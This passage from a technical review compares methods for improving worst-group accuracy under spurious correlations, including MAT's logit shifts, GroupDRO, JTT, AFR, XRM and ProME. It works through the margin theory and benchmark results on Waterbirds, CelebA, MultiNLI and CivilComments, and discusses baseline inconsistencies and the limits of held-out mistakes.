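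On the corrupted images, this validation score had a correlation of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89) with group-balanced test accuracy when the reference model used self-supervised features, and 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) when it was an ordinary network trained on the labels. The intervals overlap slightly, so the evidence that self-supervised features work better is moderate. Tsirigotis and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network can fit its training set completely, which makes the score resemble plain validation accuracy.

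## How does it differ from reweighting groups or examples?

A weight multiplies an example's loss, while a logit shift changes how large a margin the network needs before the loss becomes small. Suppose there are two classes, and the network's own logits favour the correct label by a margin m. The two losses are

weighted: w × log(1 + exp(−m))

shifted: log(1 + exp(−(m + s)))

In MAT, s is the log-odds of the correct label under the calibrated held-out prediction. In the worked example, s is 1.89 for a cow on grass and −1.89 for a cow on sand.

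At the start of training, the margin m is zero, and MAT and reweighting can produce the same gradients. MAT changes the strength of the two photographs' gradients from 0.5 each to 0.131 and 0.869, and weights of 0.26 and 1.74 would do the same. The methods can differ only as the margins grow.

### GroupDRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) requires a group label for every training example. Other researchers had proposed it before Sagawa and colleagues, whose Waterbirds paper applied it to networks that can fit all their training data and gave it a new training algorithm. GroupDRO minimizes the average loss L of whichever group g has the highest one:

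minimize over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

θ stands for the network's parameters, or weights. The ERM objective can be low even when the loss in a small group is high, whereas the GroupDRO objective falls only when the worst group's loss falls.

Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable. GroupDRO instead keeps a weight q for every group, with the weights adding up to one, and solves

minimize over θ: max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

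Each step draws a group at random and an example from that group, and then makes two updates:

1. Multiply the group's weight by exp(a × loss), where a is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
2. Update the network with the example's gradient multiplied by the group's new weight.

Suppose the four groups of cows and camels start with a weight of 25% each, a is 0.1, and the loss stays at 0.1 in the majority groups and 2 in the minority groups. After ten updates per group, each minority group has a weight of 43.5% and each majority group 6.5%. If all the losses were equal, the weights would stay at 25%.

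A simpler option is to give every group the same fixed weight. This doesn't ensure equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit than others. On MultiNLI, fixed weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for GroupDRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, the GroupDRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, GroupDRO's solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a loss of 1.0.

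### JTT and automatic feature reweighting

JTT has no group labels for training, so it gives more weight to the examples that a briefly trained network got wrong. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, write the loss of JTT's second network as

(u/|E|) × (sum of losses on the list E) + (1/|Eᶜ|) × (sum of losses on all other examples)

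where |E| and |Eᶜ| are the numbers of listed and unlisted examples, and u sets the emphasis on the list. In practice, JTT repeats the listed examples in the training data. JTT's list for Waterbirds had about 257 of the 4,795 images, so even u = 1 makes each listed image count nearly 18 times as much as an unlisted one. From the group figures given earlier, this raises the minority groups' share of the total weight from 5% to about 24%.

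All listed examples get the same weight, however badly the first network did on them. Qiu and colleagues' own method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), uses graded weights from held-out predictions, which makes it the closest weighting counterpart to MAT:

1. Train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data until it converges.
2. For each example i in the other 20%, record the probability p̂ᵢ that this network gives to the correct label.
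3. Freeze every layer except the last, and retrain the last layer on the 20% with the weights below. A penalty keeps its parameters close to their old values.

μᵢ ∝ exp(−κ p̂ᵢ) / n(yᵢ)

Here n(yᵢ) is the number of examples in the 20% with label yᵢ, which corrects for unequal classes, and κ sets how much extra weight badly predicted examples get. With κ = 0, only the class correction remains.

Suppose a held-out set has 100 cows and 100 camels, with 90% of each on their usual background. The network gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 on the usual background and 0.02 on the other.

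| κ | Weight of a minority example relative to a majority one | Minority share of total weight | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 200 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 22% | 170 |
| 2.29 | 9 | 50% | 72 |
| 4.4 | 68 | 88% | 26 |

The last column is (Σμ)²/Σμ², a standard measure of how many equally weighted examples would carry as much information. Strong weighting wastes much of the data, which is one reason AFR retrains so few parameters. On Waterbirds, κ = 4.4 brought the four groups' shares to between 15% and 31%. The best κ is probably higher on Waterbirds than in this example because an ERM network predicts many of the minority images correctly, which narrows the gap in p̂.

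AFR added about 6% to the time ERM takes, while JTT added about 205%. AFR still needs group labels to choose κ and the penalty, but on Waterbirds five labelled validation images were enough for nearly the full improvement.

AFR worked less well on CelebA, where no value of κ came close to balancing the groups. Weights large enough to help the blond men also went to a much larger group on which the network did poorly. Qiu and colleagues then trained a small network to find the best weighting from the first network's predictions and the labels, but this weighting didn't balance the groups either. With weights from the true groups, the same last layer reached 86% worst-group accuracy, compared with AFR's 82%. So the predictions lacked the information needed to balance the groups, and a different formula for the weights would not have fixed this. The same limit may not apply to MAT, because XRM's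 label flipping produces different predictions.

### Why weights can stop mattering

Once an example's margin is large, log(1 + exp(−m)) is almost exactly exp(−m). A weight w then has the same effect as subtracting log w from the margin:

w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

A weight of 10 is therefore equivalent to a 2.3-unit change in margin, which matters a lot when margins are around 3 but very little when they are around 300.

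In Puli and colleagues' account, a linear model that fits all its training data keeps enlarging its margins and approaches the largest-margin classifier. Any fixed positive weights on groups or examples lead to the same classifier. GroupDRO's objective also has this limit, because the group with the smallest margin eventually has the highest loss.

Experiments on neural networks show something similar to the result for linear models. Sagawa and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Byrd and Lipton, who found that weighting had little effect on neural networks trained without regularization (measures that limit how closely a model fits its training data). The worst-group test accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues themselves measured for GroupDRO are below.

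| Dataset and method | Trained until it fits everything | Strong penalty on large parameters | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, ERM | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, GroupDRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 65.7% | no benefit | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI, GroupDRO | 66.4% | no benefit | 77.7% |

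The penalties were 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Penalties this strong stop the network from fitting all the training data, so it fits some groups at the expense of others, and the objective determines which. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM fit the minority poorly, and its accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% even in training, compared with 97.5% for GroupDRO.

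When both methods fit all the training data, GroupDRO beat ERM by 17 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe GroupDRO as no better than ERM in this setting, which is true of CelebA and roughly true of MultiNLI. The theory only describes the result of very long training, and real networks stop well short of that.

Regularization also leaves small groups with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in it, before picking the worst group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

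The theory applies most directly to AFR, whose last layer is a linear classifier on fixed features. The held-out fifth of Waterbirds has only 959 images, and a ResNet-50 gives each one 2,048 features, so the last layer can almost certainly fit them all. With unlimited training and no penalty, κ would stop having any effect. AFR avoids this by stopping early and keeping the last layer close to its starting weights.

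### Does a logit shift avoid the problem?

Bayat and colleagues compared logit shifts with reweighting by training a logistic regression on 100 two-dimensional points with ordinary ERM, with a weight of 0.1 on half of one class, and with a logit shift on the same half. The weights changed the path of training but not its end point, the largest-margin classifier. The shift led to a different classifier. They conclude that shifting is more robust than weighting and makes it less important exactly when training stops.

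But the shift in this experiment was 2‖w‖, twice the length of the parameter vector, so it grew along with the margins. MAT adds log q̄, which stays fixed throughout training. For large margins,

exp(−(m + s)) = exp(−s) × exp(−m)

so a fixed shift turns into an example weight of exp(−s). In the worked example, this is 0.15 for a cow on grass and 6.6 for a cow on sand.

A toy case with one cow at position 1 and one camel at −1 shows the difference. The classifier's score is wx + b, and training keeps increasing w. Cows are the rare class, so we want the decision boundary closer to the camel, to leave more room for new cows. For each w, the table gives the boundary's position when b minimizes the loss.

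| Adjustment to the cow's loss | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of 10 | −1.65 | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Fixed shift of −2.3 | −1.15 | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Shift of −2w/3, growing with w | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Margin multiplied by ½ | +0.33 | −0.24 | −0.29 | −0.33 |

From w = 5 on, the fixed shift and the weight are practically the same, and their effects fade. The growing shift and multiplying the margin both keep their effect, although multiplying the margin at first moves the boundary in the wrong direction.

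Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove the general result. Their loss gives each example a weight ωᵢ, an additive shift sᵢ and a multiplicative factor Δᵢ:

Σᵢ ωᵢ log(1 + exp(−(Δᵢ mᵢ + sᵢ)))

The model is linear with two classes, and it can fit all the training data. As the limit on the size of its parameters rises, the best classifier approaches the direction of the smallest parameters that satisfy

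mᵢ ≥ 1/Δᵢ for every example i

The weights and additive shifts drop out, and only the multiplicative factors remain. An example with Δ = ½ needs twice the margin of one with Δ = 1.

With two classes, MAT is the case in which every ωᵢ and Δᵢ is 1. The theorem allows a different shift for every example, so it covers MAT's held-out shifts too. A linear model trained with MAT therefore approaches the same classifier as one trained with ERM. (For more than two classes, Kini and colleagues prove the result only for shifts that depend on the class, but the same reasoning should extend to shifts for each example.)

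### How quickly does the effect of MAT fade?

MAT's shift may still be useful despite the theorem, because training may stop long before the limit. The earlier linear model illustrates the timescale. It has 900 majority examples, 100 exceptions, a background scaled up by 5, and noise vectors with a squared length of 1,000. Suppose training finds the smallest parameters that give every training label a given probability once MAT's shift of 1.89 is included. The last two columns show how much the animal and the background contribute to the score.

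| Probability of each training label | Margin needed, usual background | Margin needed, unusual background | Animal | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.71 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.9999 | 7.32 | 11.10 | 2.52 | 3.33 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 18.83 | 22.61 | 5.71 | 9.73 |

At 99%, the animal outweighs the background, so the model correctly classifies a typical new cow on sand. The two contributions are equal at about 99.8%, and beyond that the background outweighs the animal. In the limit, the background counts twice as much as the animal, the same ratio as ERM has at every stage. This is only a rough guide, since gradient descent doesn't follow the smallest parameters exactly.

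The calculation suggests that MAT needs early stopping or a penalty on large parameters as much as GroupDRO does. MAT stops early, based on worst-group validation accuracy. Early stopping also reconciles the theorem with Bayat and colleagues' simulations, where MAT learned the core feature. If the simulated classifier was linear, as in their own theorem, that result depended on training ending in time.

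Penalizing large parameters has much the same effect as stopping training early. When Kini and colleagues trained linear models with a small penalty, the parameters eventually stopped growing, and the balanced error was close to that of an unpenalized model stopped when its parameters reached the same size. In these experiments, additive shifts sometimes did better than multiplicative factors when training stopped early enough.

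Their results with real networks are mixed. On Waterbirds, they used the true groups and trained for 300 epochs without early stopping:

| Loss | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1% (± 2.2) |
| Additive shift | 70.1% (± 2.6) |
| Multiplicative factor | 75.4% (± 2.2) |
| Both | 76.7% (± 2.3) |

The factor for waterbirds on land required a margin 3.5 times as large as for landbirds on land. The results agree with the theorem, but the additive shift came from a rule of thumb rather than from the log-odds that MAT and LC use. (Read literally, the formula for that shift makes the rare groups count for less, so the code presumably used the opposite sign.)

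On image sets with rare classes, the additive shift instead beat the multiplicative factor, by 0.3 to 5.0 points in four comparisons over 200 or 300 epochs. Kini and colleagues attribute this to the multiplicative version learning slowly at first. When all logits are zero, a factor of ½ halves the gradient of a rare example, just as a weight of ½ would. An additive shift strengthens that gradient from the first step. Using both was better than using either alone in all four comparisons, though in one by only 0.01 points.

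The theory also assumes fixed features, while a network trained with MAT learns its features during training. If the shift makes the network learn to recognize animals early, that ability could outlast the shift's direct effect on the last layer. This seems a more plausible defence of MAT than the toy experiment, but the theorem neither confirms it nor rules it out.

### Keeping some examples and discarding the rest

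Giving an example zero weight removes it, so the classifier no longer needs any margin on it. Unlike a small positive weight, this changes the result of even unlimited training. In the linear model above, keeping only 100 of the 900 majority examples reduces the background's contribution in the limit to exactly zero, because the two groups then have equal and opposite effects on it.

Selecting such a subset without group labels requires some way to find the exceptions. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use a pair of networks for this:

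1. Train a biased network, giving more weight after each epoch to the examples with the lowest loss, which mostly follow the shortcut.
2. Freeze it and train a second network with the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities added to its logits.
3. Average each example's loss over all epochs, separately for the two networks. A high average in the biased network suggests that the example breaks the shortcut. A high average in the second network suggests that its core feature is hard to recognize.
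4. Put the examples into two clusters according to their losses in the biased network. Take examples from the high-loss cluster first, and fill any remaining places from the other one. For a small subset, these come evenly from all levels of core difficulty.
5. Train a new network on the subset with ordinary ERM, giving the classes equal weight.

The logit shift thus helps choose the data but is not used to train the final classifier. The scores are training losses rather than held-out predictions. They are averaged over the whole run, so an exception that the network memorizes late still has a high score.

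The table compares worst-group accuracies for subsets of 10%, averaged over three runs. The coloured digits match their usual colour 99.5% of the time. MetaShift and UrbanCars are also image datasets.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Random 10%, balanced by true group | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
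| Fazla and Hashemi's 10% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

A random subset with balanced groups did about as well as the selected subset on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, so the benefit there seems to come from finding the groups rather than from ranking the examples within them. The ranking may matter more on MetaShift, where the selected subset was 9 points ahead. The selected subset was also ahead on the coloured digits, but the random subsets' results there had a standard deviation of 14 points.

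Discarding 90% of the data also has a cost. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

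## How much does it improve accuracy on minority groups?

MAT's worst-group accuracy is about 22 percentage points higher than ERM's on Waterbirds and 35 points higher on CelebA. On the two text datasets, the gain ranges from zero to seven points, depending mostly on which ERM result is used as the baseline.

### MAT on the four benchmarks

Bayat and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and the pretrained language model BERT for text. For each dataset, they trained 16 networks, each with a random combination of settings such as the learning rate, the weight penalty and MAT's temperature. They kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, then repeated that training with ten random seeds.

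They chose the settings twice, once using human group labels on the validation set and once using XRM's marks instead. MAT used no group labels in training in either case. The table gives worst-group test accuracies, always measured on the human-labeled groups.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
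| ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| LfF | Validation | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 50.3% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| LC | Validation | 90.5% | 88.1% | – | 70.3% |
| AFR | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| MAT | Validation | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| ERM | None | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| uLA | None | 86.1% | 86.5% | – | – |
| XRM with GroupDRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
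| MAT | None | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

MAT's best result is on CelebA, where it beats GroupDRO by 2.2 points even though GroupDRO used a group label for every training image. On Waterbirds, LC and AFR beat MAT by more than two points. On the text datasets, MAT with validation labels performs about as well as GroupDRO, since the difference on CivilComments is 0.2 points and GroupDRO's results on MultiNLI had a standard deviation of 4.8.

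Without any group labels, MAT is no better overall than XRM with GroupDRO. It is slightly ahead on CelebA and MultiNLI but four points behind on CivilComments, and it averages 79.8% over the four datasets, compared with 80.4% for XRM with GroupDRO. MAT's standard deviations are around one point, so with ten seeds a difference of less than about a point could be chance. The seeds also don't account for luck in choosing the settings, because the search tried each combination only once.

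This comparison omits bias amplification (BAM), which gives each training example its own adjustable term to absorb the shortcut. In the published results that Pezeshki and colleagues list, BAM reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, 80.1% on CelebA, 70.8% on MultiNLI and 79.3% on CivilComments without group labels. Its average is also 79.8%, and it scores 11 points higher than MAT on CivilComments.

MAT's score on CivilComments falls from 74.0% to 68.1% without validation labels. The training method is the same in both cases, so the whole drop comes from choosing different settings or a different stopping point. XRM's marks are apparently a poor substitute for the identity groups on this dataset. On Waterbirds, the marks separate the human-labeled groups almost perfectly, and MAT's score is the same with or without validation labels.

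### XRM's groups with different training methods

Pezeshki and colleagues ran GroupDRO with three kinds of groups on seven datasets. The first kind used the classes as groups, which requires no labels beyond the class labels.

| Dataset | Classes as groups | Human groups | XRM's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
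| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Coloured digits | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet backgrounds | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Average | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% |

XRM's eight-point lead over the human groups comes entirely from the coloured digits. Colour matches the label in 80% of one collection of images and 90% of the other, and the human annotations record only which collection an image belongs to, not whether its colour matches its label. Without this dataset, the averages are 80.1% for human groups and 79.5% for XRM's, which is still a good result for a method that uses no group labels.

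Pezeshki and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of using XRM's groups. MAT gets its information about the exceptions from XRM too, so these results are the best available indication of how much MAT's loss function contributes.

| Training after XRM | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard examples until groups are equal | 77.7% | 81.1% | 72.0% | 44.6% |
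| Give groups equal weight | 82.0% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| GroupDRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| MAT | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

MAT's logit shift beats fixed weights by 6 to 9 points on the image datasets and by about 3 on MultiNLI, so the choice of loss function does seem to matter. But GroupDRO does about as well as MAT with nothing more than a yes-or-no mark for each example. This fits the earlier inference that MAT's low temperatures discard most of the detail in the held-out predictions. (MAT had a slight advantage in tuning, with 16 combinations of settings against ten for the other methods.)

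### How good is ERM when somebody tunes it?

Bayat and colleagues write that they ran ERM themselves. But their ERM row with validation labels is identical to one that Pezeshki and colleagues had marked as copied from earlier work. Pezeshki and colleagues also trained ERM networks of their own and chose the settings with validation group labels. The resulting baseline leads to different conclusions about the text datasets:

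| Dataset | ERM in MAT's comparison | ERM tuned by Pezeshki and colleagues | MAT with validation labels | Gain over tuned ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 66.4% | 88.1% | 21.7 |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 55.1% | 90.5% | 35.4 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.0% | 74.6% | 2.6 |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 0 |

On CivilComments, then, ordinary training does as well as MAT when both can use validation labels.

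ERM's published results on Waterbirds vary even more. Apart from Fazla and Hashemi's own result, the highest figure from the literature in the table below comes from *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares a new method with published ones.

| Source | ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar | 57.3% | One run |
| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0% | Trained until the network fits everything |
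| Pezeshki and colleagues | 66.4% | Ten runs, after a search over ten settings |
| Puli and colleagues | 70.8% | Two runs |
| Bayat and colleagues | 72.6% | Earlier work |
| Wang and colleagues | 74.9% | Earlier work |
| Fazla and Hashemi | 81.2% | Three runs |

The ERM results span 24 points, which is more than MAT's gain over ERM on this dataset. A new method can therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on which ERM result it is compared with.

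Part of the variation comes from how long people train and how strongly they regularize. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, stopping early lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 6.7%. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports results without early stopping, after about three times the usual number of training steps on CelebA, whereas Pezeshki and colleagues keep the best network from any point in the run.

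Results also vary with class balancing. Idrissi and colleagues report that only 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, and *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) reports that only 6% of those are men, so blond men make up 0.9% of the training images. Giving the two hair colours equal total weight raises blond men's share to about 3% without using gender labels. Classes can be balanced, for example, by discarding images, repeating them or weighting them, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* finds that the choice greatly affects ERM's worst-group accuracy.

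Some of MAT's gain may come from class balancing, because its calibration matrix corrects for class frequencies as well as for the shortcut. GroupDRO with classes as its groups needs no group labels and reached 68.4% on CelebA, compared with 54.3% for ERM. Without group labels, MAT gains 21.5 points over this GroupDRO baseline and 35.6 over ERM. The smaller gain is still large, and it is a better estimate of what the held-out predictions contribute. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) points out that MultiNLI's classes are already equally common, so balancing cannot explain any gain there.

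Group labels on the validation set can help even if they aren't used in training. ERM's test result on CivilComments rose from 67.2% to 74.0% when Pezeshki and colleagues used these labels to choose its settings by the accuracy of the worst group instead of the worst class. Toxic comments are rare, and ERM networks tend to do worst on the toxic groups, so using the labels probably led to a network that flags comments more readily. The labels made no difference to ERM on Waterbirds, perhaps because the networks from all ten settings relied on the background to a similar degree.

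### Why copied results are hard to compare

Bayat and colleagues took the results for LC, AFR, uLA, JTT and LfF from earlier papers, which tuned and trained their networks differently. GroupDRO's results give a rough idea of how much this can matter. Its worst-group accuracy in MAT's comparison is 86.5% on Waterbirds and 73.8% on CivilComments, while Wang and colleagues report 91.4% and 70.0%.

These differences are large enough to change the ranking of MAT and LC. On Waterbirds, LC's 90.5% is 2.4 points above MAT's result but 0.9 points below the GroupDRO result that Wang and colleagues list, while MAT is 1.6 points above the GroupDRO result in its own comparison. On CivilComments, MAT is 3.7 points ahead of LC, yet each is within half a point of the corresponding GroupDRO result. Comparing each method with GroupDRO is a crude check, because a change of setup might not affect GroupDRO and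 LC equally. But it shows that the setup could explain both MAT's loss to LC on Waterbirds and its win on CivilComments.

The two papers may also use different groups for CivilComments. Wang and colleagues use the standard 16 overlapping groups. Bayat and colleagues list eight, but that may be the number of identities rather than the number of groups they tested. The published JTT result on this dataset is 64.3% in one comparison and 69.3% in the other.

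The comparison between MAT and XRM+GroupDRO is more reliable, because some of the same researchers worked on both and the experiments follow nearly the same protocol. Rerunning LC, AFR and BAM under that protocol would settle most of the remaining questions about how the methods rank.

### The cost in average accuracy and computation

MAT had lower average accuracy than ERM on two datasets. Without validation labels, it averaged 92.3% on CelebA, compared with 95.4% for ERM, and 79.6% on MultiNLI, compared with 82.1%. XRM with GroupDRO had an even lower average on MultiNLI, 75.8%. On CivilComments, MAT averaged 85.7%, higher than ERM's 81.3%.

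On Waterbirds, MAT's average accuracy of 90.4% falls between the two ERM averages in the comparison, 97.3% and 83.5%, so whether MAT lowered the average depends on which ERM figure is the right comparison. The two ERM figures probably differ because they weight the groups differently. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* notes that Waterbirds is the only one of the four benchmarks whose test data have a different distribution from the training data. A network that is right on 99% of the majority images and 70% of the minority images would average 97.6% with the training set's 95-to-5 mixture and 84.5% with an even mixture, which are close to the two ERM figures. MAT's 90.4% should probably be compared with the lower figure, in which case MAT improved the average on the test set. It might still do a little worse than ERM on new data with the training mixture.

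Each XRM or MAT run takes about as much computation as an ERM run, so most of the extra computation comes from searching for settings. Trying 10 settings for XRM and 16 for MAT takes 26 runs, compared with 16 for an ERM network with the same search. The difference is smaller on images because XRM trains only the last layer.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five correction methods under much harder conditions than those in the standard benchmarks. Most of the datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with a shortcut that held for 98% of at least one class. Each minority group had eight images for training and two for validation. All the methods started from the same small network, trained with ERM from random weights.

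The methods included GroupDRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR retrains a network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from every group. Another method, RR-ClArC, penalizes the network for reacting to the shortcut. The most successful was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which edits each image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether, for example, the animal has really changed. If only the background has changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The averages below are over all nine versions of the datasets. Every method had true group labels except CFKD, which doesn't use them.

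| Method | Average of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| GroupDRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The ranking favours CFKD because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which provided a lot of extra information, and because Bender helped develop it. DFR had to reuse training images, although it works better with images the network hasn't seen.

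The results for GroupDRO are more relevant to MAT. On one of the two versions of the hair-colour task, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.6% to 43.0%, whereas on the full CelebA dataset it is 33 points ahead of ERM. Eight exceptions may be too few to learn from, even with correct group labels. MAT would also have to find them, and each of XRM's twins would train on only about four images from each minority group. Choosing when to stop training would also be difficult, because accuracy on a group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that some methods did better with error-prone group labels than with the true ones, which they attribute to unreliable model selection.

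Wang and colleagues' own method, ProME, works with ordinary amounts of data. It measures how much closer each training example is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class, splits the examples into two halves by this measure, and trains a network to do equally well on both. It then saves several versions of the network, refits the last layer of each on validation data with group labels, and keeps the best. The averages below cover Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The two averages for MAT come from Bayat and colleagues' results because Wang and colleagues did not include MAT.

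| Method | Use of validation group labels | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAT | None | 82.0% |
| XRM with GroupDRO | None | 83.1% |
| AFR | Choosing settings | 80.4% |
| MAT | Choosing settings | 84.2% |
| DFR | Fitting the last layer | 83.8% |
| ProME | Fitting the last layer | 87.0% |

Wang and colleagues also copied their baselines, so small differences in this table mean little. By this rough measure, MAT is competitive with the best methods that use validation labels only for choosing settings. ProME's lead over MAT comes mainly from Waterbirds (93.1%) and CivilComments (78.7%), while MAT leads by 1.2 points on CelebA.

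A controlled experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the last layer matters more than how a method finds the exceptions. They trained four variants of ProME on Waterbirds, including one with no penalty for unequal performance. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before they refitted the last layer, and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. Refitting needs enough minority examples that the network hasn't trained on. It reached 92.5% with validation data, but only 73.8% with balanced groups from the Waterbirds training set, which has just 56 waterbirds on land. If group labels are available for a validation set, it therefore makes sense to try refitting the last layer before using MAT. It is still unknown whether MAT followed by refitting would do even better.

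Only Bayat and colleagues, who developed MAT, appear to have tested it, although they have published their code. Neither of the 2026 comparisons includes it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a method called "memorization-aware training (MAT)", but that method has a threshold for down-sampling the training data and seems to be unrelated.

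## When do held-out mistakes point to the wrong examples?

A held-out mistake shows only that a network trained on the rest of the data predicted a label different from the example's own. The example may break a shortcut, but the mistake may also have other causes that call for different treatment.

| Reason for the mistake | Example | What training should do | Effect of a larger weight or shift |
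|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks the shortcut | A cow on sand | Count it more | Pushes the network towards the animal |
| Its label is wrong | A camel on sand with the label "cow" | Correct or ignore it | Pushes the network away from the animal |
| It is rare | The only long-haired cow in the data | Learn its label, by memorizing it if necessary | Mostly speeds up memorization |
| It is ambiguous | An animal too far away to identify | Stay uncertain | Pushes the network towards a confident answer |

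MAT treats the cow on sand and the mislabelled camel identically because both have the label "cow" and a held-out prediction of "camel". In the earlier worked example, both get a calibrated probability of 0.131 and start with a gradient strength of 0.869, compared with 0.5 under ERM.

Rare examples are probably the smallest part of the problem. Feldman argues in favour of memorizing a label that nothing else in the data predicts. XRM will also miss many rare examples if the shortcut is strong, because a twin that relies only on the background will correctly classify a strange-looking cow standing on grass. With a weaker shortcut, XRM may only separate typical pictures from unusual ones. When Pezeshki and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, which has no group labels, the planes that the twins classified correctly were mostly in blue skies and the deer mostly on green landscapes. The pictures they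 misclassified were less typical.

For an ambiguous picture, a held-out probability near 50% would correctly lead to almost no shift. But MAT's low temperatures probably prevent this, because they turn a 55% guess into near certainty.

### Shape or colour?

Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the training data which feature is the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues showed this with four versions of ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two classes and two colours. In two versions, the digit's shape is the core feature and its colour is spurious, and in the other two the roles are reversed. The spurious feature matches the label in most of the training data but in only 10% of the test data. The table gives test accuracies, and its last column shows the accuracy of predicting from the core feature alone.

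| Core feature | Shape matches label in training | Colour matches label in training | ERM | XRM with GroupDRO | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM does well when the core feature is shape, which is harder to learn, and ERM does well when it is colour. But the first two versions have identical training data once the examples are pooled, as do the last two, so the data can't be used to choose between XRM and ERM.

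The argument comes from Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, who describe two ways to generate the data in the first two rows. In one, shape determines the label with 25% errors, and the colour then follows the label in 80% of one collection of images and 90% of another. In the other, colour determines the label with 15% errors, and the shape follows the label in 80% of one collection and 70% of the other. After pooling, both processes give the same four frequencies:

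| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

An algorithm that receives only these examples must produce the same classifier in both cases, and that classifier will fail in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture of inputs and labels, another process produces exactly the same mixture but has different core features. A person who reads the label "cow" knows that the grass is irrelevant, but a network receives the label only as a class number.

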